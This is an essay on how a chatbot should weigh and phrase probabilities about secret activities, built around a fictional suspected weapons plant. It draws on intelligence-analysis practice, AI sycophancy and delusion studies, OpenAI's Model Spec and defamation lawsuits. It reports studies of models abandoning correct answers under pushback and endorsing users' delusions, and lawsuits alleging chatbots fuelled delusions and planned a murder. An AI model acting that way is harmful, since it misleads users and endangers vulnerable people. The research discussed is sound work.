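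In CISAC's *Failing History* (2012), Zegart argues that the intelligence agencies' preference for consensus and consistency led them to play down dissent in both 1962 and 2002. The Cuban estimate repeated a view the agencies had already expressed three times that year, and changing it would have meant admitting that the earlier estimates were unreliable. This explanation is plausible, but two failures are not enough to establish it, because agencies presumably also value consistency when they are right.

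Selection bias affects every lesson from these cases. The CIA's own introduction to *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* counts the Cuban estimate among the greatest blunders in the history of US intelligence, and blunders are what investigators study. They rarely examine a correct judgment that a country had no secret weapons. A list of failures therefore leaves out work like the Canadian forecasts, most of which were right.

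Even good analysts will sometimes be surprised. Kent's office produced 50 to 80 estimates a year. If 60 estimates a year had each correctly given one event a 10% chance, about six of those events would have happened each year. Investigators looking into any one of them would have found overlooked clues and a doubtful assumption, and might have blamed a method that was working as well as it could.

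The selection also leaves out failures that nobody has discovered. The four cases became known because of events the public could see, such as a confrontation, a cluster of deaths, a war or a wave of illness. Investigators could establish the truth about Iraq only because an army had occupied the country, and about Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. If the agencies have judged some other programme "very unlikely" and it exists but is still hidden, nobody can yet count that judgement as a failure.

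## When the user claims secret knowledge or believes they are being watched

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they once worked in the sealed wing of the guarded plant and saw weapons there. The source of this evidence is the user, whom the model can't identify. A newspaper could look at the user's old payslips, talk to former colleagues and return a week later with harder questions. A chatbot can ask questions too, but all the answers come from the same unidentified person. Under the Admiralty code the user, like the defector, is rated F, which means that the source's reliability can't be judged.

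### What an unidentified insider adds

The formula for the defector's accusation also applies to the user's, with different numbers. Now g is the chance that the user knows the truth and reports it, and s is the chance that a user who doesn't do both would make the accusation anyway. Novelists, pranksters and supporters of the exile group could type the same sentence, and people rarely start a conversation to say that a vaccine plant made vaccines. So g should be low and s high. With g at 0.05 and s at 0.9, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and the probability of weapons work rises from 27% to 28%. It stays at 27% if the user is the defector whom the newspaper quoted.

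A user's claim of secret knowledge is much more credible if it includes something others can check, such as the name of a supplier that also appears in import records. A vivid description of a laboratory is weaker evidence, because someone who had never been there could write one. The model can explain what the account would mean if it were true, and suggest that an insider with evidence talk to a lawyer, without deciding whether to believe the account.

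The user's insistence shouldn't matter. Saying "I was there" a fifth time provides no more evidence than saying it once.

### Models that give way

Language models have often treated a user's insistence as evidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ten models, tested on seven tasks, changed 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?"

Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, though. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 replays on eleven frontier models, comparing each line of pushback with a control that left the line out. When pressed, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any reasoning. A single score for how often models change their answers would treat these two alike. *FIGS* (2026) similarly criticizes an earlier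 test because its simulated user never offers a valid reason. A model that ignored valid evidence, such as the import records, would do as well on that test as one that resisted only baseless pressure.

Huang and Zhang also found that pushback had several times more effect when a model was close to undecided. Models are often close to undecided on questions about hidden activities, so a user's insistence may be especially harmful there.

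The pressure can also continue over many messages. *SPINE* (2026) tests conversations of up to 25 turns and generates each challenge in response to the model's previous reply. This is closer to a real argument, where one concession affects everything that follows. The concession stays in the model's context for each later reply, and the user can quote it back. If the model then counts it as support for the claim, the result is circular reporting between the model and the user.

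### Two people who think someone is watching them

A user who reports being watched is also making a claim about a hidden activity, sometimes with good grounds. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) reproduces a Reddit question from someone whose ex-husband had put monitoring software on their phone, tablet and computers. He had got into their bank accounts and could change the passwords. The writer couldn't afford new devices and asked how to remove the software. A journalist who had investigated the guarded plant might have similar grounds, since a particular government would have a motive and the means to spy on them.

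Other accounts suggest a delusion. People who believe in "gangstalking" think that a large group, often thousands of people, is following and harassing them. According to *Linguistic Analysis of Online Communication About a Novel Persecutory Belief System (Gangstalking)*, they can't identify one person responsible, and their evidence is often many small acts, such as strangers clearing their throats or giving them dirty looks. They frequently say that the aim is to make them appear mentally ill. By contrast, *The Phenomenology of Group Stalking (‘Gang-Stalking’)* describes stalking by individuals as relatively common in the western world.

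Strangers clear their throats whether or not they belong to a conspiracy, so the likelihood ratio of each throat-clearing is about 1. If it is exactly 1, a thousand of them together still have a ratio of 1. But suppose someone slightly overrates each act, giving it a ratio of 1.05, and treats the acts as independent. After 200 acts the combined ratio is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, which would raise the probability of a conspiracy from one in 10,000 to about 63%. This calculation doesn't explain how delusions form, but it suggests why disputing any one incident may achieve little.

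The two accounts differ in ways that a model can detect. The ex-husband is one named person with access, a motive and a history of doing this, and a changed bank password is hard to explain innocently. Gangstalking would require thousands of people to keep a secret for no clear reason. But a person with delusions can also have an abusive partner, and real harassment can make someone suspicious of harmless strangers. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Zeneli et al., 2026) defines a delusion as a belief that stays fixed when the evidence goes against it. A single message, however strange, can't show how a person responds to conflicting evidence.

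### Thirty days of growing suspicion

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages, one for each simulated day, to 15 models. The invented user begins by mentioning stress at work and asking a reasonable question about whether companies or governments track people's data. Over the next two weeks, the user comes to suspect that algorithms are controlling friends, colleagues and family. On day 18, the user repeats the argument from good concealment by asking whether the fact that other people don't acknowledge the manipulation could be evidence that it works. By day 30, the user believes that the chatbot is an ally in exposing the plot.

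Four raters judged when each model began to treat the messages as signs of a possible mental health problem. The researchers also recorded when each model first advised the user to limit or stop using chatbots.

| Model | First clinical interpretation | First advice to step back from chatbots | Days with that advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 7 | 23 |
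| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Never | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Day 29 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | 0 |

Sterna and colleagues call Claude Haiku 4.5's response "premature medicalization", which seems right. On day 3 the user had slept badly, kept thinking about being watched through their devices, and asked whether companies could track people closely enough to influence their habits. That question has a factual answer, and the person with the controlling ex-husband could have written a similar message.

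Most of the other models changed course too late or not at all. Four treated the messages as questions about technology throughout, and six changed course only on day 21 or later. Day 21 is also when the user first asks whether the chatbot is different from other algorithms. After accepting odd claims about everyone else for three weeks, some of those six may have changed course only because the claims were now about the chatbot.

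Each model had only one conversation, and the script didn't change in response to the model's replies. A real user might have calmed down after a good answer in the first week, or left after a dismissive one.

### How a long conversation changes the answer

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models using a 116-turn conversation in which a chatbot had encouraged a fictional user's belief that the world is a computer simulation. Each model received a worrying new message after none of this history, the first 50 turns, or all of it. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all of it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant had average risk scores of 0.26 and 0.12, and they intervened more strongly when they had more history. A long conversation can therefore give a model more evidence that something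 is wrong without making its responses riskier.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. Other models wrote the next replies, and a separate model scored them for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. The combined rate for the delusion-related behaviours was 86% in the original replies, 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for GPT-5.4.

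Part of that improvement comes from the researchers having looked for conversations that had gone badly. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, and even its rate fell to 50% when they ran it again. Longer histories also made some behaviours worse. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%.

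*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,200 conversations with six models to separate the effects of delusion from those of distress. The conversations were paired, with the same invented person equally distressed in both but deluded in only one. In the delusional version, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, Llama-3.3-70B in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53–61%. When asked to assess the user's distress, the smaller models recognised it about equally well in both versions, but they were much less likely to direct the deluded user to help.

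That experiment tested delusions about spiritual missions, conscious AI and emotional dependence on a chatbot, but not about persecution. The good results for the two commercial models may not extend to a user who thinks the neighbours are spies, because a model can more easily rule out that it is a god than that somebody is watching the user's house.

A model's behaviour can also depend on how people reach it. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations with simulated users and found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the API that software developers use as on the ChatGPT website. Two tests of the same API, two months apart, gave opposite results. Scores from any of these studies may therefore be a poor guide to what a user sees today.

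### Documented harms and alleged ones

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people harmed while using chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. One user, who believed that they were being "watched" and that they had to kill OpenAI employees, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

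These people volunteered because something had gone wrong, so their logs can't show how common such cases are. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which is 560,000 people according to *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. Many of those users would presumably have had symptoms anyway. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a discussion of whether "AI psychosis" deserves its own diagnosis, says nobody has yet established a causal relationship.

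Two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included delusions and suicide. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026) describes a later suit, which alleges that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who then took her own life. A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). OpenAI says that its models encourage users to seek real-world help (Dunya News, *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness*, 2026). In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

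The suit in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* is the hardest to learn from. It alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive, then produced a plan to help her murder him. A chatbot that hears only one side of a marriage can't tell whether a husband is abusive, and treating every such account as a delusion would harm women who are telling the truth. But a chatbot can refuse to plan a murder without knowing whether the abuse is real.

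### Whether analysts' methods help

Listing alternative explanations should help the person with the controlling ex-husband. He might be using spyware, an old shared password or a device still signed in to his account, and each possibility gives the person something to check. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the phone has spyware, and an expert examination would find it 60% of the time if it were there. A clean result lowers the chance of spyware to about 15%, so it makes sense to look harder at the passwords.

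The same list could make a gangstalking believer more suspicious. If it includes an organised campaign, the user may notice only that the chatbot considers one possible. If it includes illness, that fits the belief that the campaign is meant to make its target look ill. Giving a small probability could also backfire. A statistician would read "less than one in a million" as a strong denial, but someone who has waited months to be taken seriously might hear "so it does happen". This is a guess, because the studies above mostly scored what models wrote, not how it affected readers.

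There is some evidence about how analysis affects the model itself. Aquilina and colleagues tried different instructions on the four open models that had done badly. Asking a model to assess the user's distress before replying did not reduce its support for delusions. Asking it to summarise the conversation first seemed to increase that support, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion. A matrix that includes the conspiracy as a column might have the same effect. The only instruction that significantly reduced support for delusions was to assess whether the user held a delusion and then work out how to respond.

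That approach depends on recognising delusions, which the models often did badly. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged delusions in 62% of the messages from users who were only distressed, while another small model missed 80% of the real delusions. Even a much more accurate check would flag many people who have no delusion. Suppose 1,000 users say that someone is watching them, and 100 of them have a delusion. A check that catches 90% of the delusions and wrongly flags 20% of the other users would flag 90 people with a delusion and 180 without one.

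### Support without agreement

Clinicians who treat psychosis aim for what Aquilina and colleagues call non-collusive empathy. They acknowledge that the person's fear is real without endorsing the belief behind it, and guide the person towards safety and professional help. They avoid blunt confrontation because it can make the person defensive and damage trust. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* similarly describes treatment as a balance of support and gentle confrontation, and calls colluding with a delusion clinically inappropriate.

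One objection is that this guidance is for people whom a professional has already assessed. If someone's ex-husband really is reading their messages, gently redirecting them to a therapist would be insulting and possibly dangerous. *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026) gives annotators a definition of persecutory belief that covers any belief that others intend to harm or surveil the individual. Outside a clinical setting, that definition would include this person too.

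However, a model can follow the part of the guidance that separates the fear from the belief without knowing whether the belief is true. It can respond to the fear straight away and judge the claim on its evidence. It can also avoid collusion without being cold. In Aquilina and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 supported delusions about as rarely as Claude Haiku 4.5 but was less dismissive of users' emotions, although human raters agreed poorly on what counted as dismissive.

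Assuring the user that nobody is watching would also be a mistake, because the model doesn't know that. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes a simulated user who repeatedly asks for this assurance while avoiding any evidence or alternative explanation. Reassuring this user would help them keep avoiding both.

When a user has plausible grounds for suspicion, the model should offer practical help first. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) names several clinics that give victims in-person help securing their devices, including one in New York and one in Madison. The model should also warn that the abuser may be able to read the conversation, and that suddenly removing spyware could alert them.

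When the model can't tell which kind of case it faces, it could borrow the last step of analysis of competing hypotheses and ask the user, before any check, what they would expect to find if nobody were watching. Someone who says "then the examiner will find nothing, and I'll feel better" has a good reason to get their phone examined. If the user replies that a clean phone would only prove how skilled the watchers are, another examination is unlikely to settle anything, and the user would do better to seek help with the lost sleep and fear. That answer alone wouldn't show that the user is deluded, since skilled watchers do exist.

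## What a model should say to the user

Most people who ask whether the guarded plant makes weapons have read the newspaper story and want to know whether to believe it. They have no secret knowledge and are not delusional. After the clean inspection and the defector's accusation, the probability of weapons work is about 27%. A chatbot has to turn that figure into a reply that someone may read in half a minute. Its position also differs in several ways from an intelligence analyst's.

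### What analysts have that a chatbot lacks

An analyst may have sources that a chatbot lacks, such as an agent inside the plant. But secrecy limits what analysts can tell their readers, who often have to take the description of a source on trust. A chatbot's sources are public, so it can link to each of them, and the user can check that the newspaper's only witness is the exiles' defector.

Analysts also tend to know who will read their work. When a phrase puzzled the State Department's planning chief in 1951, he asked Kent what it meant. A chatbot's user might be a student, a reporter or someone who lives beside the fence. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what the user will do with an answer. But the user can ask a follow-up question right away.

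Managers check an analyst's draft before it is sent out, but usually no person checks a chatbot's reply before the user sees it. A second model could check it, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

In October 1962, suspicion about San Cristóbal, Cuba, led to a U-2 reconnaissance flight. A chatbot can't send anyone to inspect a suspected site, but it can tell the user what evidence would settle the question, in case someone else can get it.

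Analysts also have to answer for their mistakes. After the Iraq war, official inquiries read analysts' files and published the errors they found. A chatbot makes its mistakes mostly in private conversations, and the developer may have replaced the model before anyone learns the truth. But a developer can ask a model the same question ten thousand times and study the replies, which no inquiry could do with analysts.

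Most of the analysts' practices survive these differences in some form:

| Practice | What it depends on | What a chatbot can do |
|---|---|---|
| Standard words for likelihood | A reader who knows the scale | Print the range beside the word every time |
| Separate statement of confidence | A record of the evidence | Give the reasons as well as the label |
| Letter for source reliability | Files on the source's past reports | Describe the source's access and motives instead |
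| Tracing reports to their origin | Knowing who copied whom | Do the same where the pages show it |
| Comparing explanations | Nothing secret | Do the same, with probabilities instead of marks |
| Requests for collection | Agents, satellites and inspectors | Say what new evidence would change the estimate |
| Review before release | Colleagues and time | Leave it to the developer to test answers in bulk |

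The letter for source reliability loses the most value. The defector has never reported before, and few people quoted in a news story about a hidden activity have a record that a chatbot could look up. Putting an F, which means that reliability cannot be judged, beside every name would be correct but wouldn't help the user.

### One answer for millions of people

If a thousand commentators write about the plant, each with an independent 10% chance of getting it badly wrong, about a hundred will do so, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. Readers who compare several commentators will notice that they disagree. If everyone instead asks one chatbot with the same 10% chance of getting it badly wrong, the average number of misled people is the same, but either everybody is misled or nobody is.

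Real chatbots vary their answers between conversations, so the contrast is less stark than this, but agreement between users is still misleading. Three friends who get the same answer from the same chatbot have one source, though they may well feel that they have three. If one of them posts the answer online, another chatbot may find it in a search and treat it as an additional report.

A single widely used model is also an attractive target for deception. Exiles could mislead its users by finding a false story that the model will repeat, and they could test versions on it beforehand. To mislead a thousand editors, they would have to persuade a thousand people, most of whom know something about exiles.

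A developer has more reason than any single analyst to worry about overconfidence and shared sources, and can also correct a bad habit for every user at once.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, lists private information among the reasons a definite answer may be impossible (OpenAI, 2025). That reason applies to the plant. The model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and should be more explicit when a mistake would have serious consequences.

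OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but how a model should handle the plant also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Suppose they are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. A confident "no weapons" is right 73% of the time, so it averages 0.92 points, while a hedged "no weapons" averages only 0.46. With even spacing, a confident answer always scores higher on average than a hedged one if it is more likely right than wrong. Hedging about the plant would score higher only if a confident wrong answer lost more than about 3.7 points and the other scores stayed the same.

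The model should also express doubt in conversational language and avoid percentages unless a user or developer explicitly asks for them. For a leading guess that could easily be wrong, OpenAI suggests phrases such as "I think" and "It might be". That brings back Kent's problem, since users can't tell whether "it might be" means 10% or 50%. The rule is also a little odd because OpenAI lets models give ranges for uncertain quantities. A model may say that 100 to 150 species of large animals died out in the last ice age, but not, unless asked, that a claim has a 20–45% chance of being true.

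People who ask about hidden activities are often asking how likely something is, and many won't know that they have to request a number. There is still a case for the rule that they must request one, because most questions, such as the population of Paraguay, need no probability, and a chatbot that attached one to every sentence would be tiresome.

One of OpenAI's examples is close to a case of hidden activity. A user asks why one company wants to buy another, and neither company has explained. OpenAI rejects a reply that states a motive as fact and a reply that only calls everything speculation. The approved reply gives the reported reason and another possible one, and says that neither company has confirmed anything.

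Rejecting the empty reply was right, but the approved one leaves out how likely either reason is and whether the reports share a source. Its closing remark about the lack of official confirmation would also be misleading if applied to the plant. A company may well announce a takeover, but a government would not confirm a secret weapons programme, so the lack of confirmation is almost no evidence against one.

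On objectivity, OpenAI asks the model to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but a view's acceptance may not match its evidence. An exile group and a newspaper back the charge that the plant makes weapons, but it has only one witness. Nobody in the story has suggested defensive research as an explanation, so a chatbot that went by acceptance would leave it out, even though its probability is about 22%.

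OpenAI also makes some of its rules easier to override than others. Its advice on uncertainty is a guideline, which the context of a conversation can override, so a model might take a user's impatience as a reason to drop its caveats. Objectivity and truthfulness are stronger defaults that only an explicit instruction can change. The same is true of the rule against misleading people by omission, which should prevent the model from dropping anything important.

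A company that builds its own product on OpenAI's models can give such an instruction. OpenAI's example is a chatbot instructed to argue against affirmative action, whose users may not know about the instruction. The exiles could apparently build a chatbot that always argues that the plant makes weapons, though OpenAI warns that its usage policies forbid some kinds of deception. OpenAI has promised not to use hidden instructions to make ChatGPT itself less objective.

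### The October 2026 revision

A year later OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

Objectivity remains a strong default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it. A user who writes like a supporter of the exiles should therefore get the same estimate as one who writes like a supporter of the government.

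OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. The rule about avoiding percentages may be gone too, if it counted as style, but Newsroom America doesn't mention it. Letting preference decide would be better for users who like numbers, but using percentages affects both whether people enjoy the answer and whether they understand it.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An example like the guarded plant, where the evidence points weakly in one direction and most of the reports share an origin, would help.

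Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence but prescribes no scale of words for expressing it. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

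OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the rules it publishes in the Spec. It says some behaviours, including expressing calibrated uncertainty, may need their own training techniques.

### Whether a model can meet ICD 203

In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing, a reconnaissance unit, ask how anyone could verify that a language model meets three of ICD 203's standards: objectivity, independence from political considerations, and traceability to sources. They want models that can summarise everything the intelligence agencies know about a topic, but they worry that a model can give different answers to identical questions and invent its sources. They remark that nobody would trust a human analyst who did this.

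The comparison is fair about invented sources, but it somewhat overstates how consistent analysts are. Kent's colleagues couldn't agree on what their own text about Yugoslavia meant.

Traceability looks the easiest of the three to test. A checker can open each cited page and see whether it contains the claim. This would catch an invented source, but not a model that reached its answer first and then found a page to support it. Removing the page and asking the model again would help detect this, because an answer that depended on the page should change.

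An example in OpenAI's Spec suggests a way to test political independence. Two students, Mike and Maria, submit the same proof, and the model has to give both the same score. A tester could likewise prepare two files on a guarded plant that differ only in whether the country is friendly or hostile to the United States. The final probabilities might legitimately differ, because some governments are more likely to have secret programmes. The tester should therefore give the same prior in both files, or ask only how much the defector's story should change the estimate.

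Objectivity is the hardest to measure, but a version of the same test can measure part of it. The tester can have one user suggest that the plant is guilty and another suggest that it is innocent, then compare the model's estimates.

Even a model that passed all these tests would not fully meet ICD 203 in public use, because the directive also requires analysis based on all available intelligence sources.

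### A full answer about the guarded plant

A chatbot with the evidence from the fictional case could reply like this:

> Weapons work at the plant is unlikely (20–45%). My own estimate is about 27%, but I have low confidence in it because it depends on one inspection, one witness and my assumption that about one in five plants like this would be making weapons. The whole accusation comes from a single defector, whose story the exile group and the newspaper repeat. I don't know whether the defector ever saw the part of the plant that matters, and the exiles want the government gone. The government's denial is weak evidence, because a government with secret weapons would also deny having them. The fences are weak evidence too, because any site with dangerous germs would have them. The inspectors found nothing, but they came only once and could have missed something. The plant most likely makes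 only vaccines (about 51%). It may instead do legal research into defences against germ weapons (about 22%), which a worker could honestly mistake for weapons work. My estimate would fall to about 13% if the inspectors saw nearly the whole site, and to about 11% if the defector admitted making up the story. It would rise to about 40% if the inspectors saw only a small part of the site, to roughly even if a second former employee independently gave the same account, and to about 60% if you started from the view that half of such plants make weapons.

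The answer follows ICD 203 by putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. It goes beyond the directive by printing the percentage range beside the likelihood term and adding its own percentage. Under the October 2025 Spec, an OpenAI model could give those percentages only if the user or developer asked for them.

Most of the figures in the final list come from changing one number in the earlier calculation. The second witness needs more care. If the only possibilities were weapons work or no weapons work, another equally reliable accusation would raise the estimate from 27% to 53%. But two honest workers in a defensive laboratory could make the same mistake. Multiplying each explanation's earlier product by its chance of producing another accusation gives:

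- Weapons: 0.075 × 0.75 = 0.056
- Vaccines only: 0.14 × 0.20 = 0.028
- Defensive research: 0.06 × 0.60 = 0.036

After the second witness's testimony, the probability of weapons work is 47%. The testimony mostly counts against the vaccine story, which falls from 51% to 23%, while defensive research rises from 22% to 30%. A chatbot that never considered defensive research would give that testimony too much weight.

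The last item in the list matters most, because changing the starting assumption from 20% to 50% moves the verdict from "unlikely" to "likely" without any new evidence. A user who disagrees with the chatbot about how often such governments hide weapons can see how much of the difference between their conclusions comes from that disagreement.

### Three worse answers

A chatbot could instead reply, "There is no evidence that the plant makes weapons." This is false, because a defector's account is evidence, though not strong evidence. The chatbot would also be treating one clean inspection as proof that the plant makes no weapons.

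An accusing reply might read, "A defector, an exile organisation and press reports all indicate that the plant makes weapons." Each part is roughly true, but the sentence makes one witness look like three separate sources.

The third is an empty hedge: "Serious allegations exist, but the government denies them, and it is hard to know the truth." This is accurate, but a user could learn as much from the newspaper.

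Brier scores show how much accuracy each reply can be expected to give up. Suppose readers take the denial as 0%, the accusation as 100% and the hedge as 50%, and the true chance is 27%:

| Reply | Probability the reader takes from it | Expected score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The full answer | 27% | 0.20 |
| Empty hedge | 50% | 0.25 |
| Flat denial | 0% | 0.27 |
| Accusation | 100% | 0.73 |

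The flat denial scores badly on average, but 73% of the time it would score best of the four, because the plant would turn out to be innocent. Developers who judge answers one at a time by whether they turned out right will therefore usually reward the denial, and training on those rewards would teach the model to give more flat denials. To avoid this, they have to score many answers together and penalise confident mistakes heavily enough.

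### A two-sentence version

Many users won't read 250 words. For them the chatbot could write:

> Weapons work at the plant is unlikely (20–45%), because an inspection found nothing and the whole accusation comes from one defector. I have low confidence in this estimate, and a more thorough inspection or a second witness could change it a lot.

This keeps the range, the confidence, the fact that the reports share an origin, and the evidence that would change the estimate. But it leaves out the alternatives, and without them readers may wrongly assume that if the plant is innocent, the defector must be lying.

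Similarly, OpenAI recommends that a model explaining the side effects of its advice or actions give the key points first and offer a detailed record on request. This approach also suits the plant, and it largely addresses the complaint that careful answers are too long to read. The short version still has to include the range, because people in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues barely benefited from a table of meanings that they had to click to see.

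### Objections to answering this way

The 27% comes from an invented prior of 20%, detection probability of 0.5 and likelihood ratio of 3. In a real case the model would have to estimate these itself, and critics can reasonably object that a figure calculated from guesses is still a guess, however precise it looks. A chatbot that writes "unlikely" is also relying on guesses about the inspectors and the defector, but the user can't see or dispute them, whereas a user who is given the numbers can change them.

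The critics are right when a model has no reason to prefer a prior of 20% to one of 50%. The same evidence then supports anything from 27% to 60%, and saying "unlikely" would hide that range. The model should report the whole range and explain that it comes from the starting assumption. Rounding also helps, and "about one chance in four" is precise enough for the 27%.

Giving undue respect to fringe claims is a more serious danger. A table that compares explanations gives each one a column, and a user who sees the faked moon landing beside the real one may conclude that experts are divided. ICD 203's scale would make this worse because its lowest term, "almost no chance", covers 1–5%. If the probability of a hoax is one in a million, even 1% overstates it by a factor of 10,000.

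So a chatbot should use the full form only for claims that have a real chance of being true, and otherwise just say no and explain why. OpenAI's Spec allows this. It says the model should answer plainly and avoid false neutrality where there is no valid opposing view, and may point out that a theory has no factual support. But it is hard to decide which claims to dismiss. A model that dismissed everything unfamiliar would have dismissed the earliest suspicions about Watergate. Even after a firm "no", the model can reduce the harm of a wrong dismissal by saying what evidence would change its answer.

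People in the accused country might object that a chatbot that uses the vocabulary of American intelligence agencies will be biased toward their claims. The vocabulary seems harmless, since "unlikely (20–45%)" means the same whoever wrote the scale. A preference for official sources could do harm, as could training text that treats one government's accusations as facts. The method offers some protection, because the model has to estimate how often a government, whether accuser or accused, would issue the same statement if it were false. But it doesn't correct a biased prior, so developers would still need the test with swapped countries.

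Developers can adopt some of these practices without the others, which is useful because some have little evidence behind them. Printing the range beside the word and tracing reports to their origin take little effort and have fairly good experimental support. A chatbot has little reason to fill in a matrix of contrary evidence, since trials of that method have not shown that it improves accuracy. The full answer above compares explanations but does not count the evidence against each one.

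### Accusations against named people

Suppose the newspaper names the plant's manager, and the user asks whether he is making biological weapons. The probability that he is knowingly involved is lower than the 27% for the plant, because he might not know about weapons work there. If there is a 60% chance that he would know, the probability is at most 0.27 × 0.6, or about 16%. A chatbot that gave that figure for a thousand such managers could be perfectly calibrated and still cast suspicion of a terrible crime on about 840 innocent people.

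Attributing the charge to the exiles doesn't fully solve the problem. In many countries, someone who repeats a defamatory statement can be liable for it, with exceptions such as fair reports of court proceedings. Several people and companies have sued over statements that chatbots made up:

- *Walters v. OpenAI*, filed in 2023, was the first reported defamation suit against an AI company over invented content, according to Everything-PR's *When AI Generates Your Crisis* (2026). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had not believed the statement, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters could not show fault or damage.
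- Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta over a chatbot's false statement that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. He later dropped the case.
- Starbuck also sued Google, alleging that its Bard chatbot had spread false accusations of sexual assault. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. She did not decide whether Google was liable.
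- A Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims that tied two publishers to scams. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, explains that the court treated Google's AI summaries as the company's own words. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting the ruling.

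None of these outcomes is a final judgment ordering a developer to pay damages, and courts in different countries may rule differently. In the Munich case, Google's software confused the publishers with disreputable firms and stated connections that appeared in none of the pages it linked to. Checking that each linked page supported the damaging claim and was about the same person or company would have caught both mistakes.

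The Delaware case includes an accusation of hidden activity against Google. In American law, a public figure suing for defamation has to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls Starbuck's theory for proving it "sensational". Starbuck says Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, and that the chatbot told him so. The judge would not rule this out before the two sides had exchanged evidence. But the chatbot's statement looks like very weak evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible confession whether or not its developer did anything wrong, and nobody has shown that this one has access to the facts.

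Under OpenAI's October 2025 Spec, a model should avoid errors such as damaging falsehoods about a person, which social media may amplify. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 revision puts more emphasis on privacy and obeying the law when explaining the purpose of its highest-ranking rules. A cautious chatbot could give its estimate for the plant, add that it has found no public evidence of what the manager knew or did, and decline to estimate the probability that he is guilty.

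This caution can also protect powerful people who run secret programmes. A chatbot that refused to discuss any accusation against a living person would protect a minister who had ordered the weapons as well as a technician who had never heard of them. An answer can use the minister's signed orders, budgets and public statements, with links and the minister's reply. It shouldn't name the technician unless a reliable source has published specific evidence about what that person did.
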